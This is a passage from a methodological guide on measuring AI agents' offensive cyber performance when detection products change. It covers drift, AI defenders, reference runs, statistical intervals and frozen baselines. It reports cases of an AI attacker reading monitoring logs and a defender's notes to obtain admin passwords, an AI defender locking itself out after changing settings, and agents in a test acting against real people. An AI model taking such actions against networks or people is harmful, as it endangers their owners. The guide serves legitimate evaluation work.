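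Collecting the state can also help the attacker. In one experiment in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an AI defender changed the administrators' passwords with remote commands, and the monitoring system logged the commands in full. The attacker read the log, found a new password and took over the domain. A collection program should therefore never include a password in a command, and the account it runs under should have only the rights needed to read the state.

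### When one machine of eight updates during a run

Run 7 starts at 09:00 and ends at 17:30. Readings taken afterwards match the first ones on seven machines, but the file server's security intelligence version has changed from 1.451.6.0 to 1.451.48.0. According to its event log, the server updated at 13:12. The operator had rebuilt it the day before and forgotten to block updates.

The agent triggered its first alert on a workstation at 09:04. It first connected to the file server at 12:40, and at 13:50 Defender blocked its password-stealing tool there. The agent found no other route and completed 9 of 20 steps.

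The time to first alert is still valid because the alert came four hours before the update. The new content may have caused the block, so the number of steps is not valid. The operator could restore the file server with the old content and scan the same file. If the old content also blocks it, the update probably made no difference at that point. But a file scan doesn't test rules that react to behaviour, and the agent did other things on the server after 13:12, so the operator should repeat the run with the original content and use the new run's number of steps.

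Other cases call for different decisions:

| What the logs show | Decision |
|---|---|
| The agent had no contact with the machine after it updated | Keep the run and report the update |
| One outcome was already settled before the update | Keep that outcome and repeat the run for the others |
| The agent acted on the machine after the update, and the result may depend on it | Repeat the run |
| The operator can't restore the old content | Report this run separately, and treat later runs as a new group |

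The first row assumes that each machine reacts independently. If a product combines alerts from several machines and can disable an account everywhere, an update on one machine may affect what happens on another. In that case, the operator should repeat the run.

The operator should write these rules down before the campaign. Otherwise, they may be tempted to repeat only the marked runs with disappointing scores.

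Discarding every marked run would also distort the results, because long runs are more likely to include an update. Suppose updates get through at random, on average once every 24 hours. The chance that a run of *t* hours includes at least one is then 1 − e^(−*t*/24). This is about 8% for a two-hour run and 83% for a run of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on AISI's hardened range. The remaining runs would mostly be those in which the agent quickly succeeded or gave up.

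If the tester can't repeat run 7, they can give a range. Suppose five of the other eleven runs reached the goal. With unchanged defences, run 7 would have either succeeded or failed, so the result for all twelve runs is 5 or 6 successes, or 42% to 50%. If the difference between two models is larger than the width of this range, the update can't explain it.

### AI defenders

If a range has an AI defender, the model behind it is part of the product state. In the enterprise scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6:

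| Defender | Machines taken, out of 13 | Length of the session |
|---|---|---|
| None, first session | 6 | 5 h 4 min |
| None, second session | 11 | 4 h 11 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min |
| alias2-mini, a smaller model | 11 | 4 h 45 min |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare the defended sessions with the second undefended one and conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 cut the number of machines taken by 45%. But the attacker also took only six machines in the first undefended session, when some workstations crashed. With one session per defender, the number of machines taken is weak evidence of a difference between the two models. The much longer session against Claude Opus 4.6 is somewhat better evidence.

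The state record should therefore include the following for an AI defender:

- The exact model version and the company or server that ran it. A general name such as "Claude Opus 4.6" may not be enough if the provider can change the model behind it.
- The version of the software that connects the model to its tools, including local changes.
- The full system prompt and the operator's instructions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave both defenders a prompt they had developed with Claude Opus 4.6, and they suggest this put alias2-mini at a disadvantage.
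- The defender's tools, access rights and head start.
- Its limits on time, tokens and parallel agents, and how much it used. The alias2-mini defender started 66 parallel agents in the enterprise scenario.
- Any notes or memory it kept from earlier runs, and every message a person sent it during the run.

The operator should store this part of the record where the attacker can't reach it. In an early experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacking and defending agents used the same management machine, and the attacker found the defender's instructions there, which included administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

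An AI defender also makes it harder to compare product state before and after a run, because its job is to change settings. In the same scenario, alias2-mini turned off password logins on its own machine without first installing a key, and locked itself out after four hours. The operator should compare the starting states of different runs and save the defender's command log, so that the defender's changes aren't mistaken for vendor updates.

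### What published studies record

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. In four of the networks, the attacker must deal with defences. Defences across the benchmark include antivirus software and programs that monitor a machine for suspicious activity. Some networks also have an AI defender that reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins.

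| Item | Liu and colleagues | *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model | Six named models, with a dated version for GPT-5.5 | Named models without dated versions |
| Attacker's software | Exact version for each system, such as Codex 0.133.0 | CAI 0.7.4 with custom changes |
| Operating system | Ubuntu 22.04.5 and its kernel version on the host server | Kali Linux versions for the agents' machines |
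| Detection products | Types of defence, without versions | Wazuh 4.3.10 and Velociraptor 0.6.7 in the enterprise scenario |
| Date or hash of detection content | None | None |
| AI defender's model | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini |
| AI defender's instructions | Not stated | Operator's messages, partly redacted, but no system prompt |
| AI defender's limits | Not stated | Session length and head start; costs for some scenarios |

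Both studies describe the attacker in more detail than the defences. Liu and colleagues wrote that they recorded the software and model versions to make the evaluation reproducible, and the same reason applies to recording the antivirus version. Each system made three attempts at every task, and the results often varied widely between attempts. The agents probably caused most of this variation, but without content versions a reader can't rule out a change in the defences.

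Their networks consist of Docker containers, which are easier to keep unchanged than ordinary Windows machines because a container restarted from the same stored image contains the same files. But if someone rebuilds the image from instructions that install the latest antivirus, the new image may contain a newer version of the product. The attacker's container also had a working connection for downloading extra tools. If the defended containers had one too, their detection content could have changed during a run.

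The public description of OpenCyberRange's *PostExploitBench* dataset identifies the version of the benchmark files but gives no product versions or content dates. The files may contain them, but researchers have to apply for access. If the public description also listed each defence's name, version and content hash, readers could check the product state without access to any vulnerable software.

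## Measure drift with reference runs

State records show whether the defences changed between two campaigns, but not how much the change affected the results. A new signature may have no effect on an agent or may stop it at the first step. A tester can measure the effect with reference runs, which use the same unchanged attacker each time. That attacker can be a script or an older AI model. With some products, the tester can instead replay stored traffic or logs from an earlier campaign.

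### Scripted attacks

A script performs the same actions in the same order, with the same pauses, on every run. The operator can build one from the logs of earlier AI runs by picking the techniques that agents used most often. Each step should work on its own. If step 6 needs a password that step 5 would normally steal, the operator supplies the password so that step 6 can still run if a product blocks step 5. Each run produces a list of which steps the products ignored, logged or blocked, and the operator can compare the lists from two dates.

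A script uses no tokens and can finish in minutes, so the operator can run it before every campaign. One run isn't enough, because a commercial product may react differently to nearly identical attacks, as Defender did within two days in Prinos and Brush's experiments. Suppose the products block a step in none of five runs in March and in all five in September. Of the 252 ways to distribute five blocks over ten runs, only two put all the blocks in the same month, so chance alone would produce such a split less than 1% of the time.

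A script detects drift only in the techniques it uses. If the vendor adds a rule for another technique, the script's results stay the same even though an AI agent may now fail. A script also can't look for another route, so it can reveal a new block but not whether an agent would have found a way around it.

### Older AI models

Liu and colleagues found that current AI systems can adapt their attack code to the defences on a machine. An older model can also react to a block, so its score on a rerun partly reflects its attempts to get around any new blocks.

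An AI model's results vary between runs even when the defences can't have changed, as Mythos Preview's did on The Last Ones, so the tester needs many runs to distinguish drift from this variation.

A model that succeeds in some runs and fails in others is a better reference than one that always succeeds or always fails, because its success rate can move in either direction when the product changes. On AISI's hardened range, Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and the Astra models succeeded in every run, so a stricter product could not have lowered Sol's success rate and a weaker one could not have raised the Astra models'. If no model with mixed results is available, the tester can compare a finer measure, such as the number of steps completed.

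A developer may also withdraw the model. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, changed its tasks and testing software, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it already had results for. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. Before two models, GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, were withdrawn, METR ran them on the new tasks, but with the old testing software.

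### Replay

In a replay, the operator feeds recorded traffic or logs through the old rules and then through the new ones. If the engine and settings stay the same, any difference in the alerts comes from the rules. Asad and colleagues measured changes in Snort and Suricata this way. The operator can also measure the engine's effect by keeping the rules fixed and changing the engine.

Replay works best when the products only raise alerts and nobody responds to them, because the agent would then have acted the same way under the new rules. The replay shows which runs would have gone undetected and when the first alert would have come in each of the others.

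Blocks are different because they change what the agent can do next. If the new rules would have blocked the agent at 10:15, the actions recorded after that might never have happened. When the vendor withdraws a block, the recording can't show what the agent would have done after getting through.

Closed products seldom allow replay. An EDR sensor monitors live programs and usually has no way to process recorded events as if they were live. The vendor's servers may also apply only their current models.

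| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted attack | A cheap check before every campaign, and finding which step changed | Covers only its own techniques and can't react to a block |
| Older AI model | Measuring how far drift changes an AI agent's results | Needs many runs, and the developer may withdraw the model |
| Replay | Measuring the exact effect of new rules on recorded activity | Can't show what follows a new block, and closed products seldom allow it |

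### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. A tester runs model A 40 times in March. In September, the tester runs model A 40 more times and a newer model, B, 40 times. The tester measures the share of runs in which the agent triggers no alert.

| Campaign | Undetected runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, March | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Model A, September | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Model B, September | 18 of 40 | 45% |

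Each share is only an estimate, because another 40 runs would give a slightly different number. The standard error measures this uncertainty. For the difference between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, from *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs, it is:

SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

For the two models in September, the standard error of the difference is √(0.45 × 0.55/40 + 0.15 × 0.85/40), or about 0.097. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 19 percentage points, on either side of the difference.

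| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive gain: B in September minus A in March | 15 points | about −6 to 36 |
| Same-state gain: B in September minus A in September | 30 points | about 11 to 49 |
| Estimated drift: A in September minus A in March | −15 points | about −33 to 3 |

The naive gain of 15 points is the sum of the other two figures, 30 and −15. Without the September runs of model A, the tester would have reported only that 15-point gain, which could easily be due to chance. Against the same September products, model B's gain over model A is 30 points, and its interval excludes zero.

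The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and it works poorly when almost every run has the same outcome. If 0 of 12 runs go undetected, for example, it wrongly gives an uncertainty of zero for the undetected share. An exact binomial calculation avoids this error, and most statistics packages include one.

### How to read the three differences

A tester who only wants to know whether B is better than A against the current products can ignore the March runs, because the same-state gain doesn't use them. If the tester pools them with the September runs, model A's share across all 80 runs is 22.5% and B's apparent gain falls to 22.5 points, with an interval of about 5 to 40. That interval is barely narrower than the one for the same-state gain, and the pooled estimate is biased if the products changed.

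Medical researchers face the same choice in platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group and add new treatments over time. They call patients who joined the control group before a treatment entered the trial "non-concurrent controls". The March runs of model A are the equivalent for model B. According to *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2022), a review of methods and regulatory guidance, the most common concern about non-concurrent controls is that they aren't comparable with later patients.

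Some statistical methods use the older data while allowing for change over time. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) describes Bayesian methods that rely less on older controls the more they differ from current ones. Other methods estimate a separate effect for each period. With only models A and B, estimating separate effects for March and September gives the same result as the same-state comparison, so the March runs add nothing. They can help if a third model ran in both months, provided drift affected it and model A in the same way.

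That is a strong assumption. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021) warns that these adjustments can fail when the trend differs between treatments or isn't additive on the scale of the model. Changes in detection rates can easily fail to be additive, because a model that started at 10% can't fall by 15 points as Model A did.

The interval for the estimated drift, −33 to 3 points, includes zero, but it also includes a fall of 33 points, so it doesn't prove that the products were stable. To claim stability, the tester should choose a tolerance before the test and check that the whole interval lies within it. With a tolerance of 10 points either way and a true share of 30% in both months, this takes at least 162 runs per month, even if the two measured shares are identical. With a tolerance of 5 points, it takes about 646.

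The same-state gain and the estimated drift also share the 40 September runs of model A. If A did worse by chance in those runs, B's gain and the drift would both look larger than they are. The two results are therefore not independent evidence that the defences became stricter.

The 30-point gain applies to the September products. Nobody ran model B in March, so the gap between the models could have been different then. If the vendor added a signature for a tool that only model A uses, A's share would have fallen while B's stayed at 45%, and the March gap would have been 15 points. If drift had reduced both shares by 15 points, B would have scored 60% in March and the gap would have been 30 points in both months. The results of the three campaigns are consistent with both cases.

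### How many runs it takes

A test has 80% power if it would detect a real change of a given size in 80% of repetitions. Here, "detect" means that the 95% interval excludes zero. The number of runs needed in each period is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 30% to 15%, the required number is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275)/0.0225, or 118 runs in each period. The 40 runs in the example would detect that fall only about 37% of the time. Smaller changes take many more runs to detect.

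| Fall in model A's undetected share | Runs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 30% to 10% | about 60 |
| 30% to 15% | about 118 |
| 30% to 20% | about 290 |
| 30% to 25% | about 1,250 |

On a difficult range, even 118 runs may be too many. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At those rates, 118 runs would take about 76 days on one copy of the range and cost about $20,000. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429 per solved run. With that model, 118 runs would take about 209 days and cost about $51,000. Extra copies of the range would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the token cost.

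Extra runs in September can't make up for too few in March. The 40 March runs give the drift estimate a standard error of at least √(0.30 × 0.70/40), or 7.2 points. Detecting a 15-point fall with 80% power requires a standard error of about 5.4 points, so even unlimited September runs would give only about 54% power. A tester who wants to measure drift later needs to make enough reference runs in the first campaign, or archive the product state well enough to restore it for more runs later.

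Restoring the old state also lets the tester run model A against the March and September products in the same week, with the same agent software and model version. Any clear difference must then come from the products or from an imperfect restoration.

Where replay is possible, it needs fewer runs because it compares each recording with itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the tester replays the 40 March runs of model A through the September rules. The new rules detect 7 of the 12 runs that had gone undetected, but miss one run that the old rules had caught. The undetected total falls from 12 to 6, the same 15-point drop as in the live runs. For paired results like these, the standard error is √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n*, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of runs that changed in each direction:

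√(7 + 1 − 36/40)/40 ≈ 0.067

With the same 40 runs, the 95% interval is now about −28 to −2, which excludes zero. This narrower interval covers only the effect of the rules on model A's March behaviour, while the September runs of the live model also include the effects of every other change to the range.

### Alternate the models within one period

Even if both models run in September, an update can distort the comparison when all of A's runs come first. Suppose an update arrives after run 40 of 80 and cuts each model's undetected share by 15 points. If the tester runs A 40 times and then B 40 times, only B faces the new content, and B's measured gain over A is 15 points too low. If the tester alternates the models, each makes 20 runs before the update and 20 after. Both averages then fall by 7.5 points, so the difference between them stays the same.

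Alternation can't remove drift if the update affects only one model. The result is then an average of the gap between the models before the update and the gap after it. The tester should analyze the runs before and after the update separately, though with 20 runs per model in each period, only large differences will be visible.

Alternating the models in a fixed order (A, B, A, B) can also bias the comparison. If A always runs in the morning and B in the afternoon, a daily update at noon gives B newer content than A each day. A better method is to group the runs in pairs and toss a coin to decide which model goes first in each pair.

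When one model is much slower than the other, the tester can start both runs in a pair at the same time on two copies of the range. The models should swap copies from one pair to the next, so that a fault in one copy doesn't always affect the same model. The slower model's runs are still more likely to include an update because they last longer. The tester can prevent this by blocking updates until both runs have ended, if the product allows it.

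Some runs will fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. Mathur reports that an infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. When this happens in an alternated campaign, the tester should repeat both runs in the pair, because a replacement run may face newer products than its original partner did.

The tester should also decide the number of pairs in advance. If they check the results halfway through and stop when B is ahead, they will tend to stop when B has been lucky. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig, 2025) reports a related problem in medical trials, where an interim analysis of one treatment can bias the result for a later treatment that uses the older controls. This is another reason to be careful with March runs if the tester used their results to decide how long to test model A.

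### Keep the rest of the test the same

A reference run measures the combined effect of every change since the last campaign, including changes to the attacker's set-up. The tester can attribute a difference in results to the detection products only if everything else stayed the same.

The agent software passes commands from the model to the range and returns their output. When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria. METR estimated that o3 with Vivaria had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person 94 minutes. With Inspect, the estimate fell to 78 minutes. The effect wasn't consistent, since on METR's newer set of tasks the estimates were 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. A change of agent software could still cause a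 small difference between two reference campaigns, and may affect one model more than another.

The prompts should also stay the same, including any hints about defences. If testers tell model A in March only to take control of a server, and in September also tell it to avoid detection, it may become stealthier even if the products haven't changed.

Models make more progress when they have a larger token budget. In AISI's April 2026 tests on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, while AISI tested the older GPT-4o only up to 10 million. If a tester gave model A 10 million tokens in March and 100 million in September, the higher September score might look like the result of a weaker defence. The agent software also has to keep long runs within the amount of text a model can read at once. For The Last Ones, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier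 LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes using context compaction, which shortens the earlier part of the record. A tester should keep the compaction method the same too, because it affects what information the model still has about earlier blocks.

As with an AI defender, the tester needs the exact model version. They should request a dated version if the developer offers one, and record the version reported with each response. The developer's safeguards should also stay the same between runs. AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. If a tester later reran one of them through the public service, the model might refuse to attack, and its score would then drop for a reason unrelated to the detection products.

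The range itself may change for good reasons. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations and new limits on internet access after agents in a cyber test acted against real people. An agent that could look up instructions online in spring but not in autumn may do worse for that reason alone. AISI also plans to test two starting positions in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one inside. Only the inside position resembles where the Astra models started, so runs from the outside position would be a poor measure of drift since the first version.

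### What to do when the old model is gone

When a developer announces that it will withdraw a reference model, the laboratory should alternate runs of that model with runs of its likely replacement before the withdrawal date. An open-weight model is a useful second reference because the laboratory can download it, store it and run it on its own computers, but it must be capable enough to succeed in some of the runs.

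If model A has already gone, the tester can use the first option below that applies:

1. **The operator can restore the March product state.** Run model B against it and compare the result with A's March runs. The agent software, prompts, token budget and range must also match. This gives the gap between the models against the March products.
2. **The products only raise alerts, nothing responds to them, and replay is possible.** Replay A's March recordings through the complete September detection set-up. Use the new results as A's September score, and compare B with that.
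3. **Another model from the March campaign is still available.** Run it alternately with B and report B's gain over that model. Its own change since March is evidence of drift, but the tester shouldn't use it to correct A's score, because drift may have affected A differently.
4. **Only a script is available.** Run it against the September products and compare the steps with the March list. If a step that A relied on has changed, don't claim a gain or a loss. If no step has changed, show the two scores with their dates and state how much drift would cancel the difference.
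5. **None of these is possible.** Report the two scores as separate results and make no claim about which model is better.

Under option 4 in the invented example, the tester would have only A's 30% from March and B's 45% from September. If A would also have gone undetected in 45% of runs against the September products, B's apparent gain would disappear. An unchanged result for the script makes this less likely, but still possible.

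## Replace an old baseline and report results across it

A laboratory can avoid many of these problems by archiving one product state, giving it a name and testing every new model against it. This baseline keeps the defences the same, but it goes out of date. After a year, a successful attack on it is weak evidence about networks whose owners install updates every day. Tests against current products give better evidence about those networks, but each update breaks the series of comparable results.

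In an invented example, a laboratory freezes its products in April 2026, turns off their cloud services and names the baseline Corp-2026A. It tests model A against this baseline in May. In March 2027 it tests model B against the same baseline, then alternates runs of the two models against fully updated products with cloud services on. The table gives the runs that reached the goal.

| | Corp-2026A | Products of March 2027 |
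|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14 of 40 (35%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Model B | 26 of 40 (65%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The left column shows how much the models have improved since 2026. The 50% is the relevant figure for a company that wants to know how model B would fare against today's products.

### Frozen products, current products or both

The frozen baseline is cheaper because the laboratory runs only the new model. It also works after a developer has withdrawn the old model, but it may favour newer models. The training data of a 2027 model may describe weaknesses in the 2026 products that nobody had published when model A was trained. Part of the newer model's gain over model A would then come from the age of the target.

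With current products, the agent faces what a customer would have, but the laboratory has to rerun an older model each time.

The next table assumes 12 runs per group on one copy of the range, with each run taking 15.4 hours and costing $168, the medians for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

| Plan for each new model | Runs | Time | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model on the frozen baseline | 12 | about 8 days | about $2,000 |
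| New and previous model on current products | 24 | about 15 days | about $4,000 |
| Both plans | 36 | about 23 days | about $6,000 |

A laboratory that can't run both plans for every model can test them all on the frozen baseline and test only the strongest on current products once or twice a year.

### Frozen products in antivirus tests

Antivirus laboratories have long run retrospective tests, in which they stop a product's updates and then expose it to malware that appeared afterwards. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives froze 12 products on 3 March 2015. It scanned 1,463 new malware samples with each product, then ran the samples that the scan had missed to see whether behaviour monitoring would stop them. Protection rates ranged from 47% to 99%, with Microsoft's product at 53%.

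These rates measure how well a product handles malware that its vendor hasn't seen. AV-Comparatives kept the products offline because vendors would have added most of the samples to their cloud lists before the long test ended. A new AI model attacking an old baseline has an advantage similar to that of new malware, since the vendor has had no chance to respond to the model's techniques. In 2010, AV-Comparatives warned readers not to be alarmed by low retrospective scores, because an updated product would detect more.

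Frozen products can age quickly. *VB100 Comparative Review* (Grooten, 2017) reported tests by another laboratory, Virus Bulletin. The products only scanned files in these tests, and the table shows the share of malware that three of them detected on Windows 10.

| Product | Found 1–5 days before the test, product online | Found 1–5 days after the freeze, product offline | Found 6–10 days after the freeze, product offline |
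|---|---|---|---|
| Avast | 94.2% | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| Bitdefender | 91.8% | 73.6% | 51.5% |
| K7 | 86.2% | 59.9% | 30.4% |

The drop after the freeze reflects both age and the loss of the cloud service. The last two columns are easier to compare because the products were offline in both, and Bitdefender's rate still fell by 22 points between them. Some of that fall may be because the later samples were harder to detect. A range baseline will probably age more slowly if agents mostly use tools that were public before the freeze.

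AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists no retrospective test after 2015, and its *Summary Report 2016* leaves the test out of the main series without giving a reason. Participation was optional, and AV-Comparatives ran the test only if enough vendors joined. In a 2015 forum thread started by FleischmannTV, one poster counted 18 products in the 2012 test and 12 in 2015. Another, apparently one of the testers, wrote that vendors with weak behaviour monitoring preferred not to take part.

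The posters also disagreed about the method. FleischmannTV objected that products without their cloud services behave differently from those on customers' machines, but conceded that an online test would let vendors catch up with the samples. AV-Comparatives had called this objection a marketing excuse, partly because many companies turn off the cloud connection themselves. Virus Bulletin ended its own frozen-product test because, according to its *VB100 methodology*, the test had gradually become less relevant.

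AV-Comparatives now tests updated products online but also reports how much they detect offline. In its *Malware Protection Test March 2026*, Microsoft's product detected 89.2% of files offline and 98.1% online. Panda's rates were 56.1% and 88.2%, while Bitdefender detected 97.6% both offline and online. For a frozen baseline without cloud services, a product with a small gap between the two rates is a better choice. These figures cover only consumer products and file scans.

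Offline tests still make sense for factories and power plants whose machines have no internet connection. AV-Comparatives' *Operational Technology Protection Certification 2026* (2026) covers such networks and limits its results to the exact versions and configurations tested. A range that imitates such a network can use a frozen baseline without losing much realism if real operators also update rarely.

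A range operator can also run a scripted attack against archived baselines to find when a product began to block a step. SE Labs' *Predictive malware response testing methodology* (2018) describes this approach for malware. The tester starts with the newest version of a product and tries older ones until one misses the malware. The date of the oldest successful version shows how far back the protection goes. SE Labs limits the method to file scanners and considers it unsuitable for products that rely on internet services.

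### How METR and AISI handle comparability

METR replaced its set of tasks in January 2026. It reports a model's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates for the same models before and after the change, in minutes:

| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
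| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times GPT-4's on the old version and 59 times on the new one. Dividing GPT-5's new estimate by GPT-4's old one gives 25, which is wrong for both versions. The estimates are very uncertain, and METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance. Even so, someone who reran only Claude Opus 4.5 would have concluded that the version change hardly mattered.

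METR had no new estimates for its three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it drew a trend line that combined their old estimates with the new ones for other models. The doubling time stayed at about 196 days. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates fell for both versions of GPT-4 that METR re-estimated. If the estimates for the three older models had fallen too, the combined line would have been steeper.

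METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels the two versions 1.0 and 1.1. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a later correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A version name may therefore not be enough to identify a figure, since two figures for the same model and tasks can differ depending on when someone copied them.

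AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task is closer to a frozen baseline. It keeps scores comparable but lowers them. AISI found that without the limit, models succeed so often on its shorter cyber tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon. Its much higher limit on the cyber ranges gives a better idea of what the models can do. A laboratory that tests against both frozen and current products makes a similar division.

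A token limit won't go out of date when a vendor drops support, as a detection product can, but a fixed test can still become too easy. Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the limit.

### When and how to replace a baseline

The laboratory should decide in advance what will make it replace a baseline:

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| The baseline reaches a set age, such as 12 months | Start the replacement in the next campaign |
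| A scripted attack gives different results on current products at a step that models rely on | Replace it early if the results are meant to describe current defences |
| The vendor ends support | Plan a replacement, but keep using the baseline while it works |
| The licence or program will soon expire | Finish the overlap runs before that date |
| A restore fails, or a restored copy reacts differently to the script | Stop using it until someone has found and fixed the cause |
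| Recent models succeed in almost every run | Build a harder baseline |

The twelve-month limit is a judgement call, and a new baseline can become too easy long before then. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes the expanded task set, released in January, as nearly saturated.

The replacement then goes as follows:

1. Archive the new product state and restore it on clean machines to check that the copy works. If the old baseline had cloud services off, keep them off in the new one too. The March 2027 runs in the example can't serve as overlap runs for such a baseline because their cloud services were on.
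2. Give the new baseline its own name, such as Corp-2027A, and leave the old name on the old results. If someone later corrects a setting or the scoring, add a revision number.
3. Choose at least two models that are still available, preferably one that usually fails on the old baseline and one that usually succeeds.
4. Run both models on both baselines during the same period, with the same agent software, prompts and token budget. At 12 runs per group, this takes 48 runs. If the state records show that the old baseline hasn't changed, and the attacker's set-up hasn't either, the laboratory can reuse earlier results and make only the 24 runs on the new baseline.
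5. Publish each model's change separately, with its uncertainty, calculated in the same way as a drift estimate.
6. Plot the two baselines as separate lines. Don't join them without the overlap result, and don't shift the old line to meet the new one unless the models changed by similar amounts. Two models can reveal that the changes differ, but they can't prove that every other model would change in the same way.

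If the old baseline no longer runs, the laboratory can still take models that have archived results from it and test them on the new baseline. If none of those models is available, the old series ends and a new one begins.

### How to word the result

AISI gives a useful pattern for a careful claim. Its full statement of a result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes the test set-up, the token limit, the 80% success rate and the 16 minutes an expert would need, and it applies only to similar tasks. For a range, the laboratory should add the product state. With the invented results above, a report on the frozen baseline could read:

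> Model A reached the goal in 14 of 40 runs in May 2026, and model B reached it in 26 of 40 in March 2027. Both runs used baseline Corp-2026A (products of April 2026, cloud services off). The difference is 30 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 51). These results don't show how either model would perform against newer products.

For the current products:

> In March 2027, model B reached the goal in 20 of 40 runs and model A in 9 of 40. The runs alternated between the two models, against fully updated products with cloud services on. The difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 48) applies to this range and month.

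Both sentences need the product names and versions nearby, if the licence allows the laboratory to publish them. The following sentence claims too much:

> AI success against defended company networks rose from 35% to 50% in ten months.

It compares model A on the 2026 baseline with model B on the 2027 products. It also turns two models on one range into a claim about AI and company networks in general. A corrected version is:

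> On our test range, model A reached the goal in 35% of runs against the April 2026 baseline, and model B reached it in 50% of runs against the products of March 2027. Because the defences differed, we don't treat the 15-point difference as a gain in ability.

### Checks for someone else's comparison

A reader who sees a claim that one model did better than an earlier one should check these points:

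1. Did both models face the same named baseline, or current products during the same period?
2. Does the report give the date or hash of the detection content, as well as the program version?
3. Were the cloud services on or off, and did the operator clear old alerts between runs?
4. If the baseline changed, which models ran on both versions, and did their results change by similar amounts?
5. Did the agent software, prompts, token budget and starting position stay the same?
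6. How many runs did each model make, and does the interval for the difference exclude zero?
7. How old were the products when the newer model attacked them, and does the claim go beyond products of that age?
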